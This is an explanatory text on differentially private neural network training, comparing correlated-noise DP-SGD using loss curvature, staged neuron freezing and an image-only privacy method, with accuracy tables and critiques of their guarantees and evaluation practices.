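DP-SGD adds independent noise at every step. Other methods correlate the noise across steps, so that later noise cancels part of what earlier steps added. If noise moves a weight by +1 in one step and the next step subtracts 0.6 of that same noise, only 0.4 of the original shift remains. Someone who sees every step can exploit the correlation, so the privacy calculation has to account for it.

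Correlated noise can't help in the one-signal model, where the gradients never change and every step uses all the data, because independent noise already gives the best possible ratio. In real training, however, earlier noise changes later gradients. When noise pushes a weight up the side of a steep valley in the loss, the next gradients push it back, but a weight pushed in a flat direction stays where the noise moved it.

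Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*, use this difference to choose the correlations. For a loss with curvature μ in some direction, the share of a disturbance that remains after t further steps is

(1 − ημ)^t.

After 50 steps, 0.5% remains if ημ = 0.1 and 95% remains if ημ = 0.001. The NoiseCurve method minimises the total effect of the noise on the final loss over all directions.

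The method needs public data to estimate the curvatures, but the data don't need labels. Gu and colleagues give the public images random labels, train a network on them and measure the curvature of its loss. The images don't have to closely resemble the private records. Small photographs, house numbers and chest X-rays all produced similar sets of curvatures.

| Task | ε | DP-SGD | Earlier correlated noise | NoiseCurve | No privacy |
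|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1 | 48.7% | 49.2% | 49.8% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 5 | 54.6% | 55.4% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 8 | 59.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 73.6% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 8 | 63.8% | 69.6% | 73.4% | 83.7% |

The last two rows start from pre-trained networks, so public data also supply features there. On CIFAR-10, the gain over DP-SGD is only about one point at ε = 1, where weak signals are hardest to learn. With a larger network at ε = 1, the improvement over earlier correlated noise was not statistically significant. Estimating the curvature is also impractical for models with billions of weights.

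Gu and colleagues chose their settings on validation data. They could match the earlier method's published accuracy only by tuning that method on the test set, which they describe as common practice in this field. Some published accuracies for private models are therefore probably a little too high. They also define their privacy guarantee by blanking out one record instead of adding or removing one, so their ε isn't exactly the same quantity as in the CIFAR-10 comparisons above.

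### Freezing parts of the network

Xu and Chen propose freezing whole neurons in stages. Neurons specialise during training, and some contribute little to the predictions. Freezing those keeps further noise out of their weights and concentrates training on the neurons that respond to useful features. Xu and Chen report that this improves accuracy. (They write that it reduces the feature-to-noise ratio, but evidently mean that it raises it.)

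Freezing neurons doesn't by itself change this ratio, ‖u‖/σ_n, because the noise in each active weight stays the same, but it can allow a lower clipping threshold, C. If all neurons contributed equally to each example's gradient and half are then frozen, the gradient becomes shorter by a factor of √2. Lowering C by the same factor clips no more than before, reduces σ_n by 29% and raises the ratio by 41%. This estimate isn't in the paper.

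The principle requires no public data, but a developer who ranks neurons by their responses to private images must count that step towards the privacy budget. A ranking that uses only the noisy gradients or weights does not need to be counted. As with Zhang's method, a neuron that looks unimportant on average may be the one that detects a rare signal.

### When only the images are private

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy than any of these, reaching 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4 without pre-training. However, its privacy guarantee covers only the images and treats the labels as public, whereas DP-SGD protects both.

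During training, the network assigns a probability to each class. The method replaces these probabilities with random ones that lean only slightly towards them, then computes the loss from the random probabilities and the true label. With ten classes, even a class the network gives 100% gets at most about 18% on average. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far one image can change them, so the method doesn't need to clip gradients.

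The fair comparison is with an earlier method that also protects only the inputs. It reached 78.37% at ε = 4, and Rao and colleagues improved on that by almost ten points. Comparing their result with the 56.8% that De and colleagues reached at ε = 1 would mix the effect of the method with that of the weaker guarantee. Public labels may be acceptable when a registry already publishes the diagnoses, but the diagnosis is often what a patient wants to keep private.

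Hiding an image's effect on the probabilities is not enough by itself to hide its effect on the trained weights. In the last layer, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the image's feature vector. Randomising the probabilities changes the error but not the feature vector, and the weight update uses both. DP-SGD avoids this problem by adding noise to the gradient itself.
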